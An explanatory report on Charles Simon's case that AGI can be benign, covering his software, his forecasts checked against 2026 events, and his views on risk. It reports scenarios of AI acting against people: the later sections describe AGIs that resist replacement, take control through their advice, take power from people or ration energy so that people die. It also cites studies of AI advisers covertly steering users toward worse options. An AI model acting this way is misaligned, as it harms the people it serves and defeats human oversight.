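# Charles Simon's public case that artificial general intelligence can be benign

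## Who is Charles Simon, and where has Simon made this case?

Charles Simon is an American software developer and entrepreneur. In the 2018 book *Will Computers Revolt?* and in later interviews, talks and articles, Simon has argued that computers will inevitably equal and then surpass human intelligence, and that this need not be a disaster if people prepare for it.

Simon's case concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines on his author page at the technology news site VentureBeat, *Charles Simon, FutureAI*, as an AI able to "understand or learn any intellectual task that a human can". Narrow AI is built for one kind of task, such as recognising faces. According to the AGI Society's *AGI-22* (2022), the website of an AGI research conference, the founders of the AI field set out to build general intelligence, but most researchers later turned to narrow AI because the original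 goal proved so difficult.

In debates about the dangers of AI, existential risk means the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its makers intend. Simon tends to talk about the goals people will set for AGIs, which is much the same idea.

On the podcast Adventures in Machine Learning, Simon said he took a degree in electrical engineering at the University of California, then a master's in computer science, and worked on software for designing printed circuit boards. He noticed that the standard algorithms for laying out a board had very little in common with how human designers did it, and he wanted to know why. His company Vectron Graphics was one of the first in computer-aided design. *Charles Simon*, a profile on the homeland security news site HSToday, lists the Stanford Linear Accelerator and NASA's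 Ames laboratory among his customers.

Simon's interest in brains came from helping develop one of the first paperless electroencephalographs, machines that record brain waves through electrodes on the scalp. Most of what the electrodes pick up is noise, but averaging the signal over thousands of clicks played into a patient's ear cancels the noise and leaves the response of the hearing pathway. This work made Simon curious about what neurons can and cannot do, and in 1988 he wrote a program called Brain Simulator to find out. It handled 1,200 neurons, too few for much calculation, and he put it aside. He also managed the Microsoft news site that became MSNBC's, co-founded GiftCertificates.com, and spent long stretches at sea. He was still sailing when he began Brain Simulator II, whose first version he dates to 2017.

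The book came out the following year. In AI Time Journal's *Interview with Charles Simon, CEO and Founder, FutureAI*, Simon explained its premise that within about a decade machines can acquire the basic abilities of a small child, such as knowing that objects exist and planning what to do with them, and that today's AI will then leap forward towards AGI. On risk, FutureAI (2019) added in a press release dated 14 August that the technology is inevitable and that decisions the industry makes now will affect the future of humankind.

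That release also announced FutureAI itself, a privately funded start-up with the book and the new software as its "keystones". Simon had already used the company's name in March 2019, in FutureAI's *Creating Brains in Software Video Series on YouTube* (2019). He told AI Time Journal that he had founded it as a not-for-profit development company to demonstrate the principles in the book. Whatever its legal form, he had a book and a company to promote nearly every time he spoke in public. A second release from FutureAI (2019), dated 28 August, suggested interview questions, including whether humans can keep control of such a system and "Will computers, in fact, eventually revolt?" This promotion doesn't count against his arguments, but it helps explain why so much of the public record is about software.

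### Brain Simulator II, Sallie and the Universal Knowledge Store

Brain Simulator II is free, open-source software for trying out ideas about AGI. FutureAI launched it on 22 April 2020 (FutureAI, 2020). Simon (2020) described it in *New Brain Simulator II Open-Source Software* as combining spiking neural networks with symbolic AI, which works with explicit facts and rules.

The spiking part imitates biological neurons. Each simulated neuron accumulates charge, and when the charge passes a threshold, it sends a pulse, or spike, to the neurons it connects to. Modules are pieces of ordinary program code, each attached to a cluster of neurons, that serve as shortcuts. For example, Simon said on the podcast that the brain probably uses tens of millions of neurons to judge depth with two eyes, while a programmer can do the same job in two or three lines of trigonometry.

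Simon's work with simulated neurons led him to doubt that the brain learns the way mainstream AI does. Mainstream neural networks store what they learn as finely graded connection strengths. A biological neuron can fire at most about 250 times a second, so in 40 milliseconds it can send about ten pulses. That is enough to distinguish perhaps ten values, which is too coarse for the usual training methods to work. In AI Time Journal's *Interview with Charles Simon of FutureAI, Brain Simulator II* (2021), Simon concluded that the brain must hold information mainly in whether a connection exists, with the connection's strength marking only how important the information is.

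This argument is about brains, so it does not show that artificial networks, which can use fine-grained numbers, must fall short of general intelligence. Simon allowed on Adventures in Machine Learning that such networks might reach it, but he claimed that a store of explicit links would be far more efficient.

That store of links, the Universal Knowledge Store (UKS), is a graph in the mathematical sense, a set of points (nodes) joined by lines. Simon usually illustrates it with a three-year-old who, once told that red is a color and blue is a color, can answer when somebody asks her to name some colors. The UKS does this by recording a link between "red" and "color" that the program can follow in both directions. On the podcast, Simon made the same point with nonsense words. A person who hears once that "foo" is a color can immediately include foo in a list of colors, though nobody ever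 taught that person the list. He argued that a graph could account for this but learning by slow adjustment over many examples could not.

Real synapses carry signals in only one direction, so a two-way link takes several neurons. Simon built a working version with eight neurons per node. A node has no content of its own. The node for yellow means yellow only because of its links to the spoken word, the written word, the sight of the colour and so on. Simon contends that having all this context available is one of the bases of true understanding.

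The colour example is modest by itself, since any database can list the items filed under "colour". Simon hopes to show that a single store can do this for sights, words, places and actions, and that a program could in time build the links for itself. He called creating relationships the key breakthrough for AGI. In May 2021 he still described it as the problem his team would work on next.

"Sallie" is the simulated character on which Simon tests these ideas. AI Time Journal's *Charles Simon on Brain Simulator II, GPT-3 and AGI* (2020) explains that the program stores each experience as a triple of situation, action and outcome. In a maze, the situation is a landmark, the action is a turn, and the outcome is the next landmark or the goal. By August 2020, Sallie also used this scheme to push objects. A push at the centre of an object moves it, and a push to one side also turns it, so the program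 records where Sallie stood and what the object did. It then searches these records for a push that will bring the object to a chosen spot. Simon expected the triples to work for language and even a rudimentary game of chess. He said the difficulty was searching the stored situations efficiently for one that resembles the present.

Sallie's world at this stage contained only a few kinds of object and a few words, so its successes are little evidence of how the method would perform in a richer one. By May 2021 the software could recognise a shape such as the letter B at any size, position or angle, because it stored how the strokes were arranged relative to one another. All its input still came from simulators. By the time of the podcast, FutureAI had added a robot, because Simon finds it inconceivable that a system that has learned only about words could be generally intelligent.

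The project has since gone through two more versions. Future AI Society (2024), a membership body that Simon founded, presented Brain Simulator III on 2 April of that year. Future AI Society's *BrainSim3*, the project's page for programmers, shows how the software's knowledge store saves space by inheritance. If the store records that dogs have four legs and that Fido is a dog, a query about Fido returns four legs, though nobody entered that fact. An exception, such as a three-legged dog called Tripper, overrides the rule. The store can also make one fact depend on another, as in "Fido can play fetch if the weather is sunny". Future AI Society's *Brain Simulator Thought* describes a further rewrite but doesn't date it. This version keeps inheritance and exceptions and makes every link an item that can have properties.

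### Interviews, talks and articles

Six appearances show how Simon divided his time between the software and the question of danger.

| Date | Appearance | Main subject | On risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 22 April and 14 August 2020 | First interview with AI Time Journal | The launch of Brain Simulator II, and the 2018 book | One answer |
| 24 June 2020 | Talk at the AGI-20 conference, "New Brain Simulator II Open-Source Software" | The software | Nothing in the abstract |
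| 14 August 2020 | Second interview with AI Time Journal | What Sallie could do by then | One answer |
| 6 May 2021 | Third interview with AI Time Journal | A second book, the guide to the software | Nothing |
| After May 2021 | Episode 90 of Adventures in Machine Learning | Neurons, graphs and the road to AGI | A sustained discussion near the end |
| 21 August 2022 | Talk at the AGI-22 conference, "Creating an AGI" | Building an AGI, to judge by the title | Unknown |

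Two of these dates are inferences. The first AI Time Journal interview is undated, but it refers to the recent launch of Brain Simulator II, and the 14 August 2020 interview links back to it. Other accounts put it in May 2020, which fits. The podcast transcript is also undated, but it must be later than the May 2021 interview, when FutureAI had no robot feeding its system.

The podcast is the most useful of the six for Simon's views on danger. After one of the hosts joked about the Terminator films, Simon later returned to the subject unprompted and explained why he is more optimistic than most people and where he still sees a problem. AI Time Journal asked him directly about danger in both of its 2020 interviews. He answered briefly each time, and in August he said that AGI was inevitable and that his own participation would "help keep it benign". The third interview came out the day after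 PRWeb's *AI Expert Charles Simon Publishes Guide for Creating Artificial General Intelligence* (2021), the press release for the second book, and covers only the book and the program.

Simon's conference record contains less about risk than the venues might suggest. The talk "New Brain Simulator II Open-Source Software" was part of AGI-20, the AGI Society's 2020 conference, as its entry on the conference-video site Underline confirms. Its abstract covers neurons, modules and simulators.

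Two years later, Simon had a larger part at AGI-22, held in Seattle from 19 to 22 August 2022. The conference set aside the Sunday for a general audience, under the theme "Ethical Machine Creativity". Simon spoke that afternoon, and the AGI Society's *Schedule* lists his talk as a 45-minute keynote. The programme gives a title but no abstract, so the only evidence that he may have touched on ethics is the day's theme, which is a weak hint.

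He also ran a workshop on Brain Simulator II, where people could install the program on their own laptops, and his paper "A Biologically Plausible Graph Structure for AGI" was among the posters. In their preface to the proceedings, *Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel, Iklé and colleagues (2023) thank Simon's company, FutureAI, for its "generous financial support" as a sponsor of the main sessions. Because his company helped pay for the event, Simon's invitation to speak is poor evidence of how other researchers rated his ideas. The poster is slightly better evidence, since at least two members of the programme committee reviewed every submission.

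Simon's articles appeared mostly in the trade press. "The gradual march to AGI", in VentureBeat, opens with the prediction that AGI will arrive within a decade. C4ISRNET, which covers military technology, published an article of his in November 2022. The technology blog TechTalks published another in December, and INFORMS Analytics and RTInsights each published one in February 2023. He also gave an interview to the AI news site Unite.AI. Homeland Security Today ran a profile of him, which opens with the security threats that may come with AGI. It credits him with working to get people to ask the "tough questions", but includes none of his answers.

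After February 2023, Simon's public work turned back towards the software. The Future AI Society's April 2024 announcement offers members online events, books and videos, and presents Brain Simulator III as a way to give machines common sense. It does not mention danger. The AGI Society's *Schedule* does not list Simon as giving a keynote or running a workshop during the first three days of AGI-24 that August.

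## Why does Simon expect AGI to arrive soon and by degrees?

Simon expects AGI soon because he thinks a human-level mind is much smaller than most people assume, and small enough to fit on existing computers. He also expects companies to sell each piece of AGI as soon as it works, so that it arrives by degrees.

### The size of a mind

On Adventures in Machine Learning, Simon estimated how many things a person can know. The neocortex, the part of the brain that people think with, has about 16 billion neurons. If the brain is mostly a graph, each node takes a cluster of neurons, which Simon put at about 100, so there are at most 160 million nodes. He said a big desktop computer with a terabyte of memory could hold them, which leaves roughly 6,000 bytes for each node and its links.

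Simon called the figure of 100 neurons per node speculation. His own working version needed only eight. He raised the number because brain cells die all the time without obvious loss, which suggests a lot of spare capacity, and because the brain is probably not an optimal design. At eight neurons per node, the ceiling would be 2 billion nodes. Simon said that if he was out by a factor of ten, he would need a server rack. He also tried counting what people know. Someone might know 30,000 or 40,000 words, standing for perhaps 100,000 things, and recognise a thousand faces. He argued that counts like these reach a million fairly easily, but not a hundred million.

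A bigger difficulty is that Simon counts nodes, although in his own theory a node means nothing apart from its links. In *Machine Learning Is Not Like Your Brain Part One* (2022), the first article in a nine-part series for the data science site KDnuggets, he wrote that a neuron may have many thousands of synapses, the junctions through which it signals to other neurons. At 5,000 synapses per neuron, the neocortex would have 80 trillion, and recording which neuron each one reaches would take about 340 terabytes, or 340 of Simon's desktops. He could answer that most of these synapses are duplicates, since 100 neurons do the work of one node. But then the desktop figure would depend almost entirely on the guess about redundancy.

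Simon also treats neurons as interchangeable, a simplification that Quanta Magazine (2025) traces to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described each neuron as a logic device that is either on or off. Real brain cells are far more diverse. If that diversity matters for thought, the number of neurons is a poor guide to how much a computer must store.

Simon cited Boston Dynamics' robots as evidence that software can work with fewer resources than the brain. The cerebellum, which coordinates the muscles, has 56 billion neurons by his count, while these robots move fluidly using a few microprocessors. This is a fair point about movement, but it is less clear that it applies to general intelligence, where nobody yet knows which shortcuts would work.

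Simon's other estimate starts from DNA. In INFORMS's *If It Only Had a Brain* (2023), he noted that the human genome contains about 750 megabytes (MB) of data. If 1% of it defines the neocortex, the design takes up 7.5 MB, and he thought a research team could write a program of that size in a few years. The 1% is another guess, and Simon wrote that the share might equally be 10%, or 75 MB. At around 40 characters a line, that is about 190,000 lines of code for the lower figure and 1.9 million for the higher. A small team could write the shorter program and a large company the longer one, so a tenfold error would not make the project impossible. In an undated article for HSToday, probably from 2022, he gave only the lower figure and called such a program "infinitely doable".

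However, the size of the genome limits only what a brain starts with, and Simon himself pointed out that the brain begins to modify itself as soon as it is "turned on". On Simon's estimates, a design of 7.5 MB contains 60 million bits, which is less than half a bit for each of 160 million nodes. Even 75 MB gives under four bits each. Nearly everything an adult knows must therefore come from experience. The same is true of mainstream machine learning, in which a fairly short program becomes a very large model by training on data, so the small genome is no reason to prefer Simon's graph to a neural network. The 7.5 MB also leaves out the chemistry of the living cell, which turns the DNA code into a body.

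One of the podcast's hosts pointed out that experience takes time. Simon replied that if he knew exactly what to write, he might need three years to write it, three more to bring it to the level of a three-year-old, and another 20 before it was useful. He hoped that software shortcuts could cut the wait from 25 years to three.

Simon thinks the remaining obstacle is that nobody knows what software to write. He said somebody might have the insight at any time. If he is right about the hardware, AGI could arrive soon, but his argument gives no way to predict when.

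### Why the arrival should be gradual

In *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, Simon (2023) gave two reasons to expect AGI to arrive gradually. It needs advances in computer science, neuroscience and psychology, and these will come one at a time. Many of its parts are also worth money by themselves, so a feature that helps Amazon's Alexa understand speech, or helps a self-driving car see, goes on sale as soon as it works. On the podcast he went further, arguing that AGI is inevitable if it is possible at all, because there is a market for every piece.

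The market can also slow progress. Simon's example in INFORMS was the self-driving car, whose makers add radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) because camera vision isn't safe enough. This solves the carmaker's problem but removes much of the pressure to improve machine vision.

Simon also expected abilities to advance unevenly. He asked whether a system that can pass graduate exams but can't make a cup of coffee is a general intelligence. He saw no clear answer, so he expected people to keep arguing for perhaps a decade after credible experts first say that AGI has arrived. By then, he thought, machines would surpass people in so many areas that the doubters would have to give in. In August 2020 he had told AI Time Journal that general agreement might take another 10 or 20 years.

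If weak general systems appear years before strong ones, people can discover what goes wrong while the damage is still small, and change laws and habits in response. A sudden leap from narrow AI to superhuman AGI would leave them no such chance. Simon rejects the idea of a "singularity", an abrupt take-off after which people can no longer understand events.

But a gradual process can still be fast. According to a Kirkus Reviews review of his 2018 book, *Will Computers Revolt?*, Simon predicted that computers would exceed human intelligence in 5 to 20 years and that machines a million times as smart would exist in 30. A millionfold increase is about twenty doublings, so on those dates machine intelligence would have to double every 6 to 15 months for 10 to 25 years. In *Is AI Advancing Too Quickly?*, Simon (2023) described a slower pace, with machines twice as smart as people a few years after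 matching them and perhaps a million times as smart a few decades later. Either way, most of the time for adjustment comes before machines reach human level.

Simon also thinks that hardly anyone will notice when machines reach AGI, and that every step will "seem like a good idea". Time to adjust is of little use to people who don't know they need to, and if every step is attractive, there is no obvious point at which to stop.

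### What Simon thinks machine learning lacks

In machine learning, a program adjusts itself to fit examples. Large language models, such as the ones behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, learn this way from huge amounts of text. Simon has argued for years that these models don't understand any of it and that larger training sets won't change this.

In *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, Simon claimed that a system could reach general intelligence by training alone only if it had examples of every situation it might meet. He compared this with expert systems, older programs for which engineers tried to write down all the knowledge in a field but could never write down enough. The comparison holds only if trained networks can't handle situations that differ from their examples. How well they can do so was a fair question in 2023, and researchers have since tested it.

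Simon also argued that people learn more efficiently than neural networks. MNIST, a standard training set, contains 60,000 images of handwritten digits. At one image a second, a person would need over 16 hours without a break to see them all, yet people can learn ten new symbols in about ten minutes. In KDnuggets' *The Inescapable Conclusion* (2022), which closed the series, he added that neurons have no known way to carry out backpropagation, the usual training method, which works backwards from an error to correct each connection. Like his argument about coarse neural signals, these points concern brains, and a machine with enough data and electricity can learn even if its method is inefficient.

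Simon's remaining argument is that ChatGPT has words without the knowledge they stand for. To a person, "soap bubble" is a shortcut for everything they know about how a bubble looks, floats and bursts. He concluded that an AGI needs several senses, a model of its surroundings with itself at the centre, a sense of time, and enough imagination to compare possible actions before choosing one. It also needs a common store of linked knowledge, like the one in his own software. He suggested feeding this store from "mobile sensory pods" with modules for sight, hearing, motion and speech. The system needs a body only for learning. Once it has had its experiences, Simon said on the podcast, its owner could switch off the robot and the system would keep what it had learned, just as a person in a blindfold still knows what seeing is.

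In *ChatGPT is impressive, but it may slow the emergence of AGI*, Simon (2023) applied these ideas to GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model that spring. He called ChatGPT an outstanding tool for programmers but warned that it might delay AGI by keeping researchers busy with ever larger datasets. He wrote that if a problem needed a new algorithm, nobody should expect GPT to define one.

### The forecasts against late 2026

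Simon has put dates on AGI, or on abilities close to it, several times.

| When | Where | Forecast | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | The book, according to Kirkus Reviews | Computers exceed human intelligence in 5 to 20 years | 2023 to 2038 |
| August 2020 | AI Time Journal | Success "within the coming decade" | By 2030 |
| Probably 2022 | HSToday | AGI likely within the next decade | By about 2032 |
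| November 2023 | *Is AI Advancing Too Quickly?* by Simon | Common sense could be less than a decade off, or take much longer | By 2033, or much later |

The 2023 forecast is the most cautious. Simon made it depend on investment and on researchers turning away from backpropagation. Researchers kept using backpropagation, and AI advanced very quickly anyway.

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era", and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. A week later the AGI Society, whose 2022 conference Simon's company had sponsored, examined the claim in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The society compared the model's results with tests that researchers have proposed, from Turing's imitation game to the coffee test, and noted that the field has no generally accepted test. The results were uneven,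 much as Simon had predicted. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. For some of the older tests, the society had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models.

Results on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark bear most directly on Simon's argument about coverage. The benchmark puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026) reported that, at launch, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. Six months later Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup, and 99.9% on one that preserved its reasoning between requests. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 70.3% and 100%, according to ARC Prize results quoted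 in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher on the standard setup, with 79%, as Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026). ARC Prize cautions that a perfect score would not prove AGI, but these systems can clearly cope with situations that were not in their training data.

The warning about new algorithms was reasonable for GPT-4, but it has also held up poorly. In September 2026, as the AGI Society noted, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations that describe fluids. OpenAI said that an internal model generated the proof and that Astra then formalised and verified it. Although a proof is not an algorithm, this one was not in any training set.

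Simon was closer to right about the senses. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, all of which at least one model had already got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right on every repeated attempt and close variant of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. So the models are weak roughly where Simon said they would be, but the weakness is now far smaller than he expected from machine learning.

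He also foresaw the argument over whether AGI has arrived. Huang had already announced its arrival in March 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI,'* contrasted this claim with recent research papers that disagreed. Fortune (2026) noted that Huang defined AGI in March as the ability to create a billion-dollar company, a test he did not mention in September. One expert told Information Age that there will probably never be a single test for AGI because it is "general". If Simon's decade of dispute began in 2026, it should last until about 2036. Huang and Brockman may not be the "credible experts" he had in mind, since Brockman helps run OpenAI and Nvidia invested $30 billion in the company in February (The Next Web, 2026).

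In 2022 Simon was arguing against experts who thought AGI might take hundreds of years, and his prediction of "within the next decade" now looks much more accurate. But the strongest systems came from large-scale machine learning, the approach he doubted. Huang said that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell systems, according to The Free Press Journal. This counts heavily against Simon's claim that more data and computing power could not lead to AGI. It doesn't refute his estimate that AGI could run on a desktop, because another method might need far less computing power.

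Simon could reply that these systems still don't understand anything. The ARC-AGI-3 scores are strong evidence against him if understanding means being able to use knowledge in new situations. He could instead mean something that no test of behaviour could reveal. Test scores couldn't refute that view, but it would no longer predict what machines will be unable to do.

His project has not changed direction. The Future AI Society still describes its software as modelling meaning "rather than pattern matching alone". *Knowledge Graphs For Understanding* (2025), an unsigned first-person blog post about Brain Simulator III, also says that today's AI lacks common sense. It describes a plan to use language models to turn everyday English into entries for the knowledge store and to supply hundreds of facts at a time. If Simon wrote the post, he was by then planning to use the kind of system he had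 criticised. The project's vision work was still at the stage of the MNIST digits.

Whether progress toward AGI will remain gradual is now in dispute. Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, and the company's index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. This fits Simon's view that AGI will arrive by degrees. But Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026).

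The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects a much faster transition. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), its forecasters judged that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab, so the forecast could easily be wrong. If it is right, Simon's decade of argument will last less than two years, and people will have about that long to adjust, rather than the decades he expected.

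## Why does Simon think AGI can be benign, and what dangers remain?

Simon thinks people and AGIs will have very little to fight about, because AGIs will not want the things people fight over. He sees more danger in the earlier years, when the first AGIs still obey their owners, some of whom may mean harm.

### The argument about motives

Simon (2019) gave the fullest version of this argument in *Will computers revolt?*, which he adapted from a chapter of his book for the journal Technological Forecasting & Social Change. He started from reinforcement learning, in which programmers give a system goals and it repeats whatever behaviour brings it closer to them. Programmers use this method because they can't write a rule for every situation. Simon concluded that a system's behaviour follows entirely from its goals, so choosing safe goals is most important.

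Human goals come from evolution. The struggle to survive made people territorial, possessive and quick to retaliate, and groups go to war when they lack resources or room to expand. In Simon's view, stories about murderous robots give these traits to machines. He told Adventures in Machine Learning that the Terminator films are really about people with human failings and vast power. He asked what people have that a machine would want. An AGI has no use for food, mates or land, and Simon would give it the goals of collecting, building and spreading knowledge.

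An AGI also doesn't need to fear death, because it can survive the loss of any hardware it runs on if its owner keeps backups. Simon added that a survival instinct would be a commercial defect. Developers often replace their machines, and a system that resisted replacement would get in their way, so he expected such designs to lose out to more compliant ones.

Simon thought later AGIs would choose their own goals, so he compared what AGIs and people need. Machines need raw materials, energy and factories to make more machines, while people need air, water, food, living space and energy. Energy is the only need they share, so he expected AGIs to compete with one another more than with people. He also doubted that they would multiply without limit, since the urge to reproduce is another product of evolution.

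But the lists are too short. People need raw materials too, and mines, factories and power stations take up land. Energy is a major exception, because food, heating and transport depend on it. Simon imagined an energy crisis in which thinking machines ration power, keep enough for themselves and leave many people to die. He thought people might call that an act of war, even if a human government would have made the same choice.

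A machine can also do harm without hostility. Simon pointed out that people hunted the American bison almost to extinction, killed wolves for threatening cattle, and now endanger whales that get in the way of fishing fleets. He worried that machines might come to see people as a risk or an inconvenience, and might not care about human famine or disease. He mentioned HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that kills most of its crew because its makers chose its goals badly. Simon treated the scenario mainly as science fiction, although people who fear extinction from AI regard badly specified goals as a central problem.

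### From obedience to independence

Simon describes two periods. For the first few generations, AGIs do whatever their owners ask. After that, they set goals of their own.

In Simon's first period, a few large machines would work under close human supervision, and the law would hold the people in charge responsible for accidents, as it does with drivers. The machines would start as advisers. Executives already consult spreadsheets before making financial decisions, and Simon expected AGIs to offer opinions as well as figures. With experience, the AGIs would be right more often than people. Generals would also consult AGIs. Simon thought it unlikely that anyone would give the machines complete control of weapons, but he expected them to gain control over more and more of society because people kept following their advice. Everyone who benefited would protect the arrangement, so a president,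 for example, would be unlikely to unplug an AGI that had helped win the election.

Recent experiments suggest that machines may not need a long record of success to gain this influence. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference, the study of what causes what, to analyse data with an AI agent and recommend a policy. At each of four decisions in the analysis, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time, against the 50% expected by chance. When they had to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's points, but only 15% mentioned the agent. The quality of the advice can't explain the high rate of agreement, because the agent's position was random. But both options were reasonable, so the specialists risked little by going along.

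People also follow bad advice. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues, in which 233 participants consulted AI advisers about financial or emotional decisions. Some advisers had a hidden instruction to promote an inferior option. They raised the odds that participants would prefer it by roughly five to eight times, and at least three-quarters of participants still called them helpful. Simon expected machines to gain influence because their advice was good, but these results suggest that they could also gain it with bad advice.

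He expects the second period to begin quickly. On the podcast, he said that a dangerous AGI must be clever enough to carry out a harmful plan but not clever enough to see that it is a bad idea. Within a few generations, the machines would think so fast and know so much that people would become "about as interesting as trees". These machines would then explore space, make their own discoveries and build their own civilisation.

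A machine might still turn destructive, by accident or because somebody designed it that way. Simon expected the other AGIs to deal with it, because it would threaten them too. They would track down and destroy all its backups, and that prospect would deter others. He thought they would regard a machine that harmed people much as people regard someone who tortures animals.

But deterrence works only on a machine that cares whether it survives, and Simon argued in the same article that AGIs need not care. The comparison with animals is not very comforting either, because people punish cruelty to animals but still destroy their habitats.

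Even if everything goes well, not everyone would call Simon's future benign, and he conceded that some people would find it bleak. In the 2019 article, he imagined a smaller human population living in comfort while machines made all the great discoveries. He compared people to pets and wrote that the machines would remove the few who were "incapable of being constructive". He expected the takeover to need only decades or perhaps a century but still seem gradual, and compared it to Homo sapiens replacing Homo erectus over some 50,000 years without any individual noticing. He found no evidence that sapiens exterminated erectus deliberately, but erectus did die out. Existential risk includes humanity permanently losing control of its future, so even Simon's peaceful scenario may qualify.

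### Misuse by people

Simon worries most about who will own the machines in the first period. In HSToday, he named Russia, China, North Korea and Iran as possible first owners of a powerful AGI. He added terrorist groups such as ISIS and Al Shabaab in *Artificial general intelligence (AGI) and national security*, published by TechTalks in December 2022. He thought a despot with an army of robots was possible, but he expected owners to use AGI mostly to sway public opinion, manipulate markets, spy on enemies and blackmail people. Companies and rich individuals might do the same. He also told AI Time Journal in 2020 that a malicious AGI might itself manipulate elections and install obedient leaders, which would be cheaper and less messy than war.

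Researchers and security agencies can now check two of these warnings, about persuasion and hacking, whether or not the systems of 2026 count as AGI.

AI can persuade people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and rated it again. Compared with a non-political chat, AI moved opinion by about 13 points and elite debaters by about 8. The 56 debaters included four world champions, who had chosen the issues and prepared in advance. In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers.

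The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of checkable claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were false. This supports Simon's fear that AI could help people spread a distorted version of the news.

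Five to ten months later, however, the shift in opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who answered again. Most people outside an experiment would also never sit through such a conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a more realistic approach by giving some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of this shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation, which shifted opinion by 21 points. Since a chatbot can't force anyone into such a conversation, the researchers concluded that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy.

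The 2026 US midterm elections also showed no sign of the "vastly more effective" election manipulation that Simon predicted AGI would bring. Tadepalli (2026) reports in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of the spending, yet they lost heavily, and in key races the polls had underestimated the Democrats by about four points. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters got a reply from only 1.7% of them. Too many factors affect an election for these results to rule out a small effect, and findings about advertisements may not apply to conversations with AI.

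His warning applies more to the makers of popular chatbots than to campaigns. A company could shift the opinions of millions of users by one point at once, in whichever direction it chose. A one-point shift in opinion on one policy is not the same as a one-point shift in the vote, but it could matter in a close contest. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise suggested that persuasive AI could give power to the companies that build it, even if every campaign had equal access.

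The warning about hacking has held up better. Simon wrote in HSToday that AGIs could attack weaker computer systems much more efficiently than human hackers do. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Martin (2026) explained in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that attackers had taken AI tools meant for testing an organisation's own defences and used them against other people's systems. The tools search exhaustively, learn from failure immediately and cost little to run. The FBI warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using one of these tools, Artex.

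The NCSC added that these attacks exploited no new kinds of weakness, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. The attacks were also easy to detect, though the agency warned that later tools might be stealthier. In its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the agency judged that AI was unlikely to change what hostile actors want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. Simon has a similar view of the first period, in which the motives are still human. By December the agency took a graver tone in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

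Simon feared that a hostile power would build AGI first, but he did not foresee how the attackers would get their tools. In 2026 they mostly used cheap open models, which anyone can download, or bought illegal access to other companies' models.

### What people should do to prepare

Simon's first piece of advice is to choose the goals of AGIs well. In AI Time Journal, he said that AGIs built as explorers and innovators would bring huge rewards, while "machines of conquest" might conquer their makers. In 2019 he wanted AGIs to have the goals of being pleasant, useful and safe. He also hoped that developers would prioritize an off switch, because an AGI running on many servers in different places would otherwise be very hard to stop. These aims are sensible, but he did not explain how a developer could check that a machine had really learned the intended goals, or would keep them once it could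 choose others.

Simon also wants people to solve their own problems, above all environmental ones. In August 2020 he said that whether AGI threatens human existence "depends entirely" on how people handle the next few decades, because overpopulation, war, pollution and dwindling fuel might make people look like a danger to the machines. If people don't solve these problems, machines may do it for them, and far more harshly. He cited China's limits on births, which many people there accepted as necessary. If machines imposed the same limits on all of humanity, he wrote, people might consider it equivalent to genocide.

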